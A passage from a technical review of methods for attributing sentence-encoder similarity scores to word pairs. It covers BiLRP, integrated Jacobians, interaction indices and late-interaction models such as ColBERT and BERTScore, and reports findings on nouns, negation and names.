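Attributing the score to the input vectors would avoid this problem, since those vectors don't yet contain anything from neighbouring words. The effect of "kitten" on the vector for "drinks" would then count towards "kitten". But integration takes the most steps at the input, and the approximate variant already agrees less with the exact one at layer 9 than at layer 11. A user of integrated Jacobians therefore has to accept attributions that are less closely tied to individual words or less accurate, or else use much more computation.

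### BiLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches the input without any integration steps. It starts with an output of the network and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit k distributes its relevance Rₖ among the units j that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions qⱼₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (qⱼₖ / Σⱼ qⱼₖ) Rₖ

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. If the contributions had been 3 and −1, it would pass back 0.9 and −0.3.

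Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to similarity scores, at first for images. In their derivation, relevance passes from pairs of units in one layer to pairs of units in the layer below. Doing this directly would take far too much memory, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. They proved that a program gets the same result by running ordinary LRP once for every coordinate m of each embedding and multiplying only at the end:

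Rₛₜ = Σₘ Rₛₘ Rₜₘ

Here Rₛₘ is the part of coordinate m of one text's embedding that LRP assigns to token s, and Rₜₘ is the same for token t in the other text. The pair's score is again a dot product of the two tokens' shares of their texts' embeddings. This method, called BiLRP, differs from integrated Jacobians only in how it computes the shares.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, applied BiLRP to sentence encoders. Transformers need special rules because some of their operations, such as layer normalisation, would otherwise lose relevance during the backward pass. Doubling every entry of a centred vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same. The derivative in that direction is therefore zero, and multiplying the inputs by their derivatives gives contributions that add up to almost zero. BiLRP treats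 the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the operation linear, so the contributions add up to the output again.

The method also treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. A token's new vector is then a weighted sum of the other tokens' contributions, so the method can pass relevance back along those weights. It distributes relevance through the nonlinear activation functions in the feed-forward networks in proportion to the activations. These rules change only the backward calculation, so they don't affect the score.

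Because BiLRP treats the attention weights as fixed, it ignores how words influence those weights. Suppose "drinks" raises the attention weight on "milk" from 0.2 to 0.6, so that "milk" contributes 0.6 to some coordinate instead of 0.2. BiLRP assigns the whole 0.6 to "milk", although 0.4 of it depends on "drinks". Integrated Jacobians account for changes in the attention weights along the path. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes another version of LRP that divides relevance between the attention weights and the value vectors, then passes the weights' share back to the queries and keys.

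BiLRP's entries don't add up exactly to the score either. Eberle and colleagues proved that they do in networks that set negative values to zero and have no biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its result. Transformers have biases, and a constant can't be attributed to any word. Vasileiou and Eberle found that their rules brought the total much closer to the score and that biases can explain the remainder. BiLRP leaves unassigned any part of the embedding that doesn't come from a token, much as integrated Jacobians depend on a reference.

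### What a table costs

A single-text explanation needs one backward pass through the encoder at each point, because the score is one number. A table of pairs needs the derivatives of every coordinate of both embeddings. According to Opitz and colleagues, both methods need two backward passes per embedding dimension, or 1,536 for an encoder with 768 dimensions. Integrated Jacobians need these derivatives at every integration step, which makes 76,800 sets of derivatives at 50 steps and more than 1.5 million at 1,000. A program can process many steps in one batch, and for a late layer it only has to go back through part of the encoder.

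Vasileiou and Eberle reported that BiLRP with 768 dimensions took about two minutes per pair of texts on an Nvidia P100 with 12 GB of memory. That graphics card dates from 2016, so newer hardware should be faster. At that speed, explaining the 1,379 pairs of the STS test set one after another would take about 46 hours. Explaining a single search result would take far longer than retrieving thousands of documents.

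Memory can also become a problem. The Jacobian for a text of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each has about 59 million entries, or 236 MB at four bytes per entry. For 500 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, it has more than eight billion entries and takes up about 34 GB, unless the program adds up each token's numbers as it goes.

The factored form reduces computation because a token's share of its text's embedding doesn't depend on the other text, so a program can store the shares and reuse them. To explain how a query matches 100 documents, it has to process 101 texts instead of 200. It could also compute the shares in advance for documents that rarely change. Eberle and colleagues reduced computation by adding a layer that projects the embedding to fewer dimensions. Using 100 dimensions instead of 768 lowers the number of passes for a pair of texts from 1,536 to 200, but the projection may alter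 the scores.

*TensorLens* (2026) describes a way to save memory that may suit BiLRP. It fixes a transformer's attention weights, activations and normalisation at their values for a given text, which makes the whole network a linear function. Forward-mode differentiation can then use this function's Jacobian without storing all of it on the graphics card. The paper applies the idea to single texts, not to similarity scores.

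### Interactions from game theory

Other methods need no derivatives at all. They hide tokens in both inputs, record the scores, and look for interactions. InteractionLIME, which Moeller and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, extends LIME in this way. It fits the model

f(z, z′) ≈ zᵀWz′ + c

where z and z′ record which parts of each input are present, and the matrix W holds the contributions of the pairs. With 1,000 samples, it worked well for captions but poorly for images. A caption of about ten tokens and an image of about 200 patches have some 2,000 pairs, so there were fewer samples than numbers to estimate.

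*MultiSHAP* (2025) uses an extension of Shapley values to pairs. For tokens i and j and a set S of other tokens, it computes

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

where v is the cosine similarity when only the listed tokens are visible. This is the four-term difference again, now averaged over all possible sets S, with weights that depend on the size of the set.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use a simpler average. Each of the other tokens is visible with the same probability p, independently of the rest. At p = 0.5, all sets count equally. At p = 0.7, most tokens usually remain visible, so the encoder sees fewer inputs that look nothing like normal text or images. Their method, FIxLIP, finds the interactions by fitting

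v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

to the scores of many partly hidden inputs, where M is the set of visible tokens and the sums run over the tokens and pairs in M.

Independent hiding saves computation with bi-encoders because a program can hide parts of each input separately, encode each version once, and then compare all versions of one input with all versions of the other. About 1,450 versions of each input give the two million scores that Baniecki and colleagues used per explanation. This made the encoder's part of the work more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. It isn't known whether the weights in the Shapley version can be separated in the same way.

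FIxLIP was designed for images and text, but two short sentences would be an easier case. If "The kitten drinks milk" and "A cat slurps something" have four tokens each, there are only 16 ways to choose which tokens to hide in each sentence. Running the encoder once on each of these 32 versions would be enough to score all 256 combinations. Those scores would then be used to estimate 37 numbers: a constant, eight for single tokens, 12 for pairs within a sentence and 16 for pairs across the two. This is far less work than 1,536 backward passes. Each extra token doubles the number of versions, however, so longer texts require sampling. The number of pairs also grows quickly. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues reduce this number by keeping only the most important tokens or only the 5,880 pairs that link the caption to the image.

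FIxLIP's entries differ slightly in meaning from those of integrated Jacobians, which assign everything to pairs across the two inputs. FIxLIP also has terms for single tokens and for pairs within one input. Single tokens matter because a fully hidden text still has an embedding, and a word in the other text can move that text closer to this embedding or further from it. Shifting the reference to zero, as in the exact variant, removes such effects. Pairs within a text matter because of contextualisation, which integrated Jacobians include in each token's share. Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians did worse in their tests of which tokens matter most because the method leaves out these terms, although it did better at matching words to objects.

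*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) later applies FIxLIP to an encoder for medical images and text, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) addresses how to approximate the interactions.

Even a perfect fit of this kind has no terms for groups of three or more words. If an encoder matches "hot dog" with "sausage", the match depends on three words together, since neither "hot" nor "dog" means a sausage by itself. FIxLIP spreads this effect over the pairs "hot" and "dog", "hot" and "sausage", and "dog" and "sausage". Integrated Jacobians divide it between the two pairs that include "sausage". A reader who sees a contribution from "dog" and "sausage" in either table could easily conclude that the encoder had confused an animal with food.

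## What word-pair attribution has found in sentence encoders

Each word-pair table describes one score, but patterns across hundreds of tables can show what an encoder generally relies on. Most of the work with integrated Jacobians used all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder from 2021, or versions of it further trained on the STS benchmark. The work with BiLRP used SBERT, an early family of sentence encoders built on BERT, and SGPT, which is built on a GPT-style language model. For newer encoders, most of the evidence comes from editing the words in a text and measuring how the scores change.

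### How many pairs make up a score

In 2023, Möller and colleagues computed tables for 1,000 sentence pairs from the STS test set with their best shifted encoder. On average, the 5% of entries with the largest absolute values in each table added up to 77% of the score. For two texts of ten tokens each, that would be five entries out of 100.

The average is misleading, because the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. For many sentence pairs, the largest entries added up to far more than the score or to a negative number. Suppose a pair has 100 entries and a score of 0.6, and its five largest entries are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and −0.1. Those five add up to 0.95, or 158% of the score, so the other 95 must add up to −0.35. Dissimilar sentences probably explain part of the variation, since their scores are close to zero and small differences become large percentages.

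Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the word pairs to get the standard deviation below 5 points, and 92% to get it below 2 points. A list of five word pairs may correctly identify the strongest matches, but it often misrepresents how the encoder produced the score.

This finding is based only on attribution, and the figures come from one encoder. Opitz and colleagues describe raw tables as "relatively flat" and difficult to interpret. Their 2026 toolkit, which also supports multilingual and search encoders, can reduce a table to a few links, for example by linking two tokens only if each has its largest entry with the other. The links are easy to read, but they no longer add up to the score.

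### Nouns, subjects and who did what

The 2023 study also found that the encoder focused on nouns and verbs. Vasileiou and Eberle got a similar result with BiLRP on all 1,379 pairs of the STS test set. In SBERT, the combinations with the most relevance were nouns with nouns, nouns with the separator token, and nouns with verbs. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest thinking of similarity as a "bag of interactions".

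A profile of word classes doesn't show whether an encoder matches the right nouns. Plain BERT, with its start token as the embedding, had a profile much like SBERT's, but its correlation with human ratings was 20.3, compared with 84.7 for SBERT.

In 2024, Möller and colleagues ran a parser on the STS test set and counted which grammatical roles occurred in the top 10% of each table's entries. Pairs of two subjects were the most common, at about 7%, and other pairs with matching roles, such as two predicates or two objects, also ranked high. The unmodified encoder and the exact variant gave similar results for these pairs but not for mixed ones, such as subject–object pairs, which were much more common in the exact variant. These counts partly reflect the sentences themselves, because nouns and subjects are common in any text.

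Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, studied the same question without attribution. They generated 256 sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes." from a template, computed the cosine for each of the 32,640 pairs, and used regression to estimate how much each shared element raised it. The coefficients are in standard deviations of the cosine:

| Shared element | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-distilroberta-v1 | Plain BERT |
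|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

In the two sentence encoders, a shared subject counted about three to four times as much as a shared verb. BERT showed a much flatter pattern with the same words, and the results were similar when Nikolaev and Padó repeated the experiments with other words. This suggests that the difference did not arise just because the chosen verbs were closer in meaning than the chosen nouns.

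The next test used sentences with a subject and an object. In all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing both in the same roles raised the cosine by 2.98 standard deviations, and sharing both with the roles swapped raised it by 2.85. The encoder therefore places "The cat chases the dog" almost as close to "The dog chases the cat" as to another sentence with the cat as subject and the dog as object. Sharing nouns also raised the cosine more than sharing a long description. When the subject came with a phrase such as "whose photo was in the papers", sharing the phrase added 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 2.14 for sharing the subject and object.

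The attribution study found that words in the same grammatical role dominate, while the controlled sentences show that roles hardly matter. Both findings can be true because when two natural sentences mention the same cat, it is often the subject of both. A large subject–subject entry therefore doesn't mean that the encoder distinguishes who is chasing whom. The emphasis on nouns has independent support, at least for encoders of that generation, but only attribution supports the ranking of grammatical roles.

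Relying on nouns is not necessarily a mistake. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) reports that related nouns also affect people's ratings of relatedness much more than any other word class. Nearly ignoring who did what to whom is harder to defend, since a lawyer searching for cases in which a tenant sued a landlord does not want cases in which a landlord sued a tenant.

### Stop words in a search encoder

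In 2026, Opitz and colleagues examined how a search encoder treats stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". They used a small MiniLM model trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. For queries and their matching passages in its validation data, they added up the attributions of each passage word. Of the totals for stop words, 97.6% were within 0.05 of zero. Totals for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70, though many were also near zero. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a total of 1.70 must include a surplus from the references or be offset by negative entries elsewhere.

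Opitz and colleagues conclude that the model learned to ignore stop words. Contextualisation makes this less certain, because part of a stop word's effect may be attributed to neighbouring words. The conclusion also rests on attribution alone, for one encoder tested on the kind of data it was trained for. Deleting the stop words and checking whether the search results change would be a direct test. The researchers' stop-word list, from the language-processing library NLTK, includes "not" and "no". A model that ignored every word on the list would therefore ignore negation too, but the study gives no separate figures for these words.

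### Negation and opposites

In 2024, Möller and colleagues tested negation by comparing each of 87 STS test sentences containing a simple "not" with the same sentence without it. If the encoder captured the word's meaning, "not" should usually lower the similarity score. But the total attribution to "not" was negative in only 16% of cases for the unmodified encoder and 9% for the exact variant. In 90% of cases, the attribution was also small, at less than 8% of the score for the unmodified encoder and less than 14% for the exact variant.

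In one clear exception, "not" lowered the similarity between "you are not disclosing key info" and "you are disclosing key info". In another encouraging example, from the 2023 study, Möller and colleagues found that the encoder linked "not" and "good" in one sentence about coffee with "bad" in the other.

The 87 tables may understate the effect of negation, because at layer 9 the vector for "disclosing" may already reflect the "not" before it. Negative entries are also less reliable than positive ones.

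One test of opposites used 23 sets of three adjectives. Each set gave two pairs of sentences, one with synonyms, such as "This house is beautiful" and "This house is pretty", and one with opposites, such as "pretty" and "ugly". The opposites generally had lower attributions than the synonyms, but rarely negative ones. This may not be an error, because "pretty" and "ugly" both describe a house's appearance, and the STS scale gives some credit to two sentences on the same topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises the usual definition of semantic similarity for depending mainly on topic and leaving out negation.

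Tests of search results don't have the problems of negative attributions. In *NevIR* (2023), each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries that each fit one of them. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same document both times, so it does worse than guessing. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models:

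| Model | Type | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Bi-encoder | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Bi-encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Language model that reorders the documents | 77.3% |

People pass every item, whereas the encoder that Möller and colleagues used as their starting point scores 8.1%. That score supports their finding without relying on attribution. GritLM's result shows that a single embedding can represent more about negation than older encoders did, although van den Elsen and colleagues couldn't identify why GritLM did better.

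Training on negation helps, but it can make ordinary search worse. Training on NevIR's data raised the NevIR score of the bi-encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 from 11.1% to 50.1%. Its ordinary search results got worse, and it scored only 0.06 on MS MARCO, on a measure that is 1 when a relevant passage always comes first. Van den Elsen and colleagues then chose a version from earlier in training that balanced the two tasks, and it scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The training didn't improve the bi-encoder's results on a second dataset, which has queries such as one for Dutch flowers other than tulips, so the model may have learned the patterns of one dataset rather than how negation works.

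Other researchers have tried different remedies. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders on sets of three contrasting texts written by a large language model and finds that the variety of examples matters more than their number. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* proposes a component that adapts existing embeddings.

Two studies from July 2026 suggest that the problem persists in models that compare text with images or sound. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in its image models, adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected this change poorly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in WAVE-7B, an audio model, negating a sound changed the text embedding only 12% as much as replacing it with a different sound.

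If sentence encoders resemble those image models, a near-zero attribution for "not" means only that the cosine barely depends on the negation, which the embedding may still encode. Neither study tested ordinary sentence encoders, and the NevIR scores cover models released by early 2025. Negation was therefore still a weakness of most bi-encoders in 2025, but these results don't show how 2026 sentence encoders handle it.

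### Words that always weigh heavily

Some words contribute a lot when they appear in both texts. In their 2024 study, Möller and colleagues computed tables for 148,315 pairs of Quora questions and recorded the entries that paired a token in one question with the same token in the other. They then ranked every token that occurred at least 30 times by its average attribution. Punctuation ranked lowest in both versions of the encoder. The tokens near the top included place names such as "Kerala" and "Pune", emotions such as "anger" and "boredom", and assorted topics such as "hacking" and "furniture".

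The rankings of the two versions correlated at 0.81. The exact variant also gave great weight to certain numbers, with an average of 0.399 for "2500" compared with 0.236 for "anger". In the unmodified encoder, the highest-ranked number was only 91st.

A heavy weight on "Kerala" can be sensible, because two questions that share a rare word are more likely to be about the same thing than two that share "how". But a fixed weight becomes a problem when the texts otherwise have little in common. Möller and colleagues give an example using only scores, comparing "A puppy was born in X" with "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?" with different places as X. The unmodified encoder's score was above 0.3 for Auckland, Cambodia and Granville, but 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA.

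Newer encoders are sensitive to names too. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) made 20 versions of each film summary by randomly replacing the names of people and countries, then compared the versions with one another in 19 encoders. The plot stayed the same, but the average cosine was 0.774 for all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.779 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.76 for Voyage AI's voyage-3-lite. Book summaries gave similar results.

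Gte-base averaged 0.95, but it gives high cosines to most texts, so this doesn't prove that names matter less to it. Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat any value below 1 as bias. That is reasonable for a task about plots, but names need to count when a user is searching for news about a particular person, as Manchanda and Shivaswamy accept.

Their opening example is less convincing. In one story, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. In 18 of the 19 encoders, this story was closer to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to one in which Jelani feeds it. But the Jelani story also replaces "injured" with "wounded" and rewords almost everything else, so the result may reflect shared words in general, not just the shared name. The experiment with film summaries avoids this problem by changing only the names.

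### Right scores for the wrong reasons

Matching repeated words can produce accurate similarity scores as long as texts that share words also share a meaning. Vasileiou and Eberle looked for such matching in BIOSSES, a set of 100 pairs of biomedical sentences with similarity ratings from five experts. For each model, they took the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest scores and listed the five token pairs with the most relevance. SBERT's list included "leukemia" with "leukemia", "cancer" with "cancer" and "mutual" with "mutually". Plain BERT's list was similar. SGPT's list contained more specialised terms, such as "miR-223" (a molecule that regulates genes) with "regulates", but also included "regulated" with "of".

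All the models were less accurate on pairs that the experts considered dissimilar. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that matching terms is enough when two sentences are close in meaning, but fails when they differ by a negation, for example. This is plausible, but the lists come from only 25 sentence pairs per model and rest on attribution alone. SGPT's advantage over SBERT was also small, with a correlation of 69.6 against 66.7.

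The comparison across languages fits the same explanation. With both sentences in the same language, BERT models without similarity training had correlations of 47.3 to 58.5 with human ratings. When multilingual BERT compared an English sentence with a translated one, the correlation fell to between 24.8 and 35.5. BiLRP assigned less relevance to noun–noun and verb–verb pairs in the English–German comparison than in the English-only one. Sentence encoders trained on translations may behave differently.

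Researchers call a correct result with an irrelevant cause a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unconscious cues. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for such effects in similarity models, but all of their evidence comes from images.

PubMedCLIP correctly gave similar embeddings to X-rays of patients with COVID-19, but BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the images. A classifier using these embeddings was 88.6% accurate. On images from the more varied of two sources, it was only 75.2% accurate and wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of negative cases.

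Kauffmann and colleagues also confirmed by experiment that a cause suggested by attribution affected a model's predictions. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to pictures of every kind of truck, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they then removed the internal features that responded most strongly to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%.

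They expect the approach to extend easily to other kinds of data, including the representations in language models, but did not try it. In sentence encoders, the experiments with names and controlled sentences come closest to this kind of test, because they change the words and measure the effect on the score. The biomedical finding still needs such a test. Researchers could insert "leukemia" into both sentences of unrelated pairs, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo, and check whether SBERT's scores rise more than the experts' ratings.

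## Scores built by matching words or statements

Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP work backwards through an encoder that has reduced each text to one embedding. Some models instead keep a vector for every token, compare the tokens of the two texts directly and add up the best matches, so the word pairs are part of the calculation itself.

### ColBERT

The best-known of these models is ColBERT, a search model built on BERT. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, call its design "late interaction", because BERT encodes the query and the document separately and the two meet only in the last step. *PyLate* (2025), which introduces a software library for such models, describes them as ordinary encoders without the pooling step. ColBERT shortens each token's vector with a learned matrix, scales it to length one, and computes

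S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

MaxSim scores a document against a query by taking each query token's highest cosine similarity to any document token and summing these values. It has no learned parameters of its own.

Suppose the query is "Kitten drinks", the document is "Cat slurps milk", and the cosines between their tokens are:

| | cat | slurps | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **kitten** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
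| **drinks** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

"Kitten" matches "cat" with a similarity of 0.8, and "drinks" matches "slurps" with 0.7, so the score is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. "Milk" has no effect on it. If the texts swap roles, the score also includes the best match for "milk", which is 0.6, and rises to 2.1. This asymmetry suits search, where a document should cover the query but may contain much else.

*ColBERTSaR* (2026) calls a query of 32 tokens and a document of 512 a common setting. These form 16,384 token pairs, but only 32 of them enter the score. A word-pair table for an ordinary encoder often needs most of its entries to reproduce the total score.

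The short list leaves out information because MaxSim ignores every match after the best one. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) examines searches in which the right document missed the top ten. On one dataset, NanoArguAna, the right document had stronger matches than the top-ranked wrong one beyond roughly the best 10% of tokens.

ColBERT also pads short queries to a fixed length with mask tokens, the placeholders that BERT learned to replace with words during pretraining. Each mask token gets a contextual vector, and its best match is added to the score like any other token's. If a query takes up eight of 32 positions, mask tokens contribute 24 of the 32 matches in the score. Khattab and Zaharia intended them to let the model add search terms or give existing ones more weight, and found them essential to ColBERT's accuracy. A display that draws links only from the query's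 own words therefore leaves out part of the score.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use the same kind of matching to grade machine translations against a human reference translation. They match in both directions and take averages instead of sums. For a reference x with m tokens and a candidate y with n tokens:

recall R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

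F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With "Kitten drinks" as the reference and "Cat slurps milk" as the candidate, recall is 1.5/2 = 0.75, precision is 2.1/3 = 0.70, and F1 is about 0.72. On a dataset of shortened texts, the correlation with people's ratings of how much meaning survived was 0.64 for recall and 0.36 for precision. Precision correlated more strongly with ratings of grammar, at 0.47 compared with 0.29 for recall.

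An optional weight gives rare tokens more influence. It is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the token. If "kitten" had a weight of 3 and "drinks" a weight of 1, recall would be (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7)/4 = 0.775.

Raw matches can look stronger than they are because token vectors, like embeddings, crowd together. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled every score to (score − b)/(1 − b). Rescaling lowered one German-to-English system's F1 from 0.943 to 0.664, which implies that random pairs of English sentences score about 0.83 on average. A cosine of 0.85 between two tokens may therefore be only weak evidence that they are similar in meaning.

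Strong matches can also hide factual errors. Zhang and colleagues compared how people and BERTScore ranked 560 translations from best to worst. One translation said that a lack of English kept people out of the job market, when it should have said German. People ranked it 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st. A list of the matches would probably have paired "German" with "English", so a reader checking it could have caught the mistake.

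### Optimal transport

MaxSim and BERTScore let several tokens choose the same partner. Optimal transport gives every token a limited amount of weight to share out. If the tokens of one text have weights aᵢ and those of the other have weights bⱼ, with each set adding up to 1, the method looks for a table of non-negative numbers T that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ (1 − xᵢ · yⱼ)

subject to row i adding up to aᵢ and column j to bⱼ. *ColNanoVDR* (2026), which uses the method to train a model for searching document images, compares such a table to the word alignments of machine translation.

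In the example, "kitten" and "drinks" have a weight of 1/2 each, and the three words of the other text have 1/3 each. The best table is:

| | cat | slurps | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **kitten** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **drinks** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Multiplying each weight by its cosine gives 0.267 for "kitten" and "cat", 0.233 for "drinks" and "slurps", 0.1 for "drinks" and "milk", and 0.05 for "kitten" and "milk", a total of 0.65. "Kitten" is linked to "milk" only because "cat" has too little weight to match all of the weight on "kitten". *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) points out that this balanced version can't handle words without a counterpart, since it forces every word to match. An unbalanced version relaxes the constraints but requires choosing how strongly to penalise unmatched weight.

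According to *ColNanoVDR*, a small change in the vectors can switch the best table from one alignment to another. This makes the table a poor target for training and an equally poor basis for an explanation. MaxSim has the same weakness. If the cosine of "drinks" and "milk" rose from 0.6 to 0.71, "drinks" would be linked to "milk" instead of "slurps", though the score would rise only from 1.50 to 1.51.

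A common remedy is to add the term ε Σ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ to the quantity being minimised, which spreads the weight over more pairs. When ε is very large, every pair in the example gets a weight of 1/6, and the total falls to 0.45, the average of all six cosines.

Optimal transport is more complex than BERTScore's matching, but it has not clearly made scores more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested two variants of it on translations from seven languages and found no consistent gain over BERTScore. In the simplest setup, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.680 for German, compared with 0.655 and 0.661 for the two variants. For Turkish, it was 0.727, compared with 0.715 and 0.728.

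### Reading matches off an ordinary encoder

*MaxSimE* (Brito Chacon and Iser, 2023) uses ColBERT's matching to explain encoders that compute their scores in another way. It takes the contextual token vectors of a query and a retrieved document, and links each query token to the document token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Brito Chacon and Iser applied it to search results from the LoTTe benchmark and report that it can give faithful explanations "under certain conditions".

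The arithmetic of pooling shows why conditions are necessary. If an encoder averages m token vectors h for one text and n token vectors h′ for the other, the dot product of the two embeddings is

e(a) · e(b) = (1/mn) Σᵢⱼ hᵢ · h′ⱼ

All pairs count, not just the best ones. If the token vectors in the example have length one, the dot product is the same 0.45 that optimal transport reached at a large ε. The two links that MaxSimE would draw supply 1.5/6 = 0.25 of it, and the four pairs without a link supply the remaining 0.20. (Cosine similarity then divides everything by the same number, which leaves these proportions alone.)

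MaxSimE's links can therefore explain a ranking only if the other token pairs add little to the score, or add about the same amount for every document. A user can check this by ranking the documents with MaxSim on the same vectors and comparing the result with the encoder's own ranking. Agreement would be some evidence that the links explain the ranking, though two different calculations can agree by coincidence. If the encoder keeps only the start token's vector, the links are not part of its similarity calculation.

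MaxSimE needs no backward passes, so it takes far less compute than integrated Jacobians or BiLRP. Vasileiou and Eberle use a similar comparison of token embeddings as a baseline in a test where the right answer is known in advance.

### Which words produced a match

ColBERT's score is made up of matches between word vectors, but Khattab and Zaharia state that these vectors are contextualised, meaning that each also depends on the surrounding text. A match between "kitten" and "cat" may therefore come from the words around them, as it may in a word-pair table for a late layer.

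In a simplified example, each token vector has three numbers, the first two for what the word itself contributes and the third for what the rest of its sentence contributes. "Kitten" and "teapot", in separate sentences about spilled milk, might get (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The words' own contributions don't overlap, but the cosine is still 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The match between "German" and "English" may come partly from this effect, because the sentences around the two words were so alike. It may also come from the words themselves, which both name languages, and the ranking alone can't separate the two causes. In real vectors, the contributions of the word and its context aren't in separate coordinates.

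In ColBERT's defense, the model does compute its score by summing the matches, so breaking the score down this way requires no reference input or integration path and leaves no remainder. If the cosine of "kitten" and "cat" drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and is still the highest in its row, the score drops by exactly 0.1. No attribution for a pooled encoder gives a similar guarantee about its individual entries.

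The defender is right that the matches completely explain the final step, and the critic is right that they don't explain the layers before it at all. So a list of matches shows that these two positions added 0.8 to the score, but not that the score would fall if someone replaced "cat" with "dog".

The methods for bi-encoders could also explain the earlier layers, because each match is a dot product of two vectors that the model computed separately. BiLRP could divide the 0.8 among all the words of both texts. With vectors of 128 numbers, that would take 256 backward passes for each match, while the matches alone require no computation beyond the score itself.

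### Accuracy and storage

Late-interaction models can be readable without being less accurate, at least in search. *Quantifying and Expanding the Theoretical Capacity of Late-Interaction Retrieval Models* reports that models with MaxSim often outperform those with one vector per text, and proves that MaxSim can exactly reproduce the dot product of non-negative sparse vectors. The advantage of late interaction over cross-encoders is speed. Khattab and Zaharia used it to reorder search results more than 170 times faster than a BERT cross-encoder did.

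The main drawback of storing a vector for each token is the space required. For a 200-token document, an encoder with 384 dimensions stores 384 numbers, while a model that keeps 128 numbers per token stores 25,600, about 67 times as many. Hugging Face's *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026) reports that an uncompressed index of token vectors was about 42 times the size of one from a small single-vector model. Compression reduced the token index to 92 MB, not much more than the roughly 80 MB that a single-vector model with 4,096 dimensions needed.

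Compression can change what a match refers to. *ColBERTSaR* replaces each document token's vector with the nearest of a fixed set of anchor vectors, which saves space and lets the search engine treat the anchors like words in an ordinary index. "Kitten" in the query then matches an anchor that stands for many similar tokens, rather than the particular "cat" in the document.

### Matching statements

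Links between single words often make poor explanations. A lawyer comparing two judgments wants to know which findings they share, and a link between "tenant" and "lessee" is of little help. The same matching formulas also work on larger units. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) aligns paragraphs from two kinds of company disclosure to find what they share and what is new. It keeps a link only if each paragraph is among the other's most likely matches and their cosine similarity is high enough. It uses optimal transport because picking the single best match may fail when several paragraphs in one document address the same point in the other.

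Paragraphs usually make several points, however, so another approach has a language model break each text into short statements first. The vaccination example might come out like this, with invented cosines:

| Statements from "A vet vaccinated the kitten on Monday" | Cosine with "Someone vaccinated an animal" |
|---|---|
| A vet vaccinated an animal | 0.9 |
| The animal was a kitten | 0.5 |
| It happened on Monday | 0.1 |

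The general sentence has a match of 0.9 in the vet sentence. From the vet sentence to the general one, the average best match is only 0.5, and the table shows that the day is missing from the general sentence.

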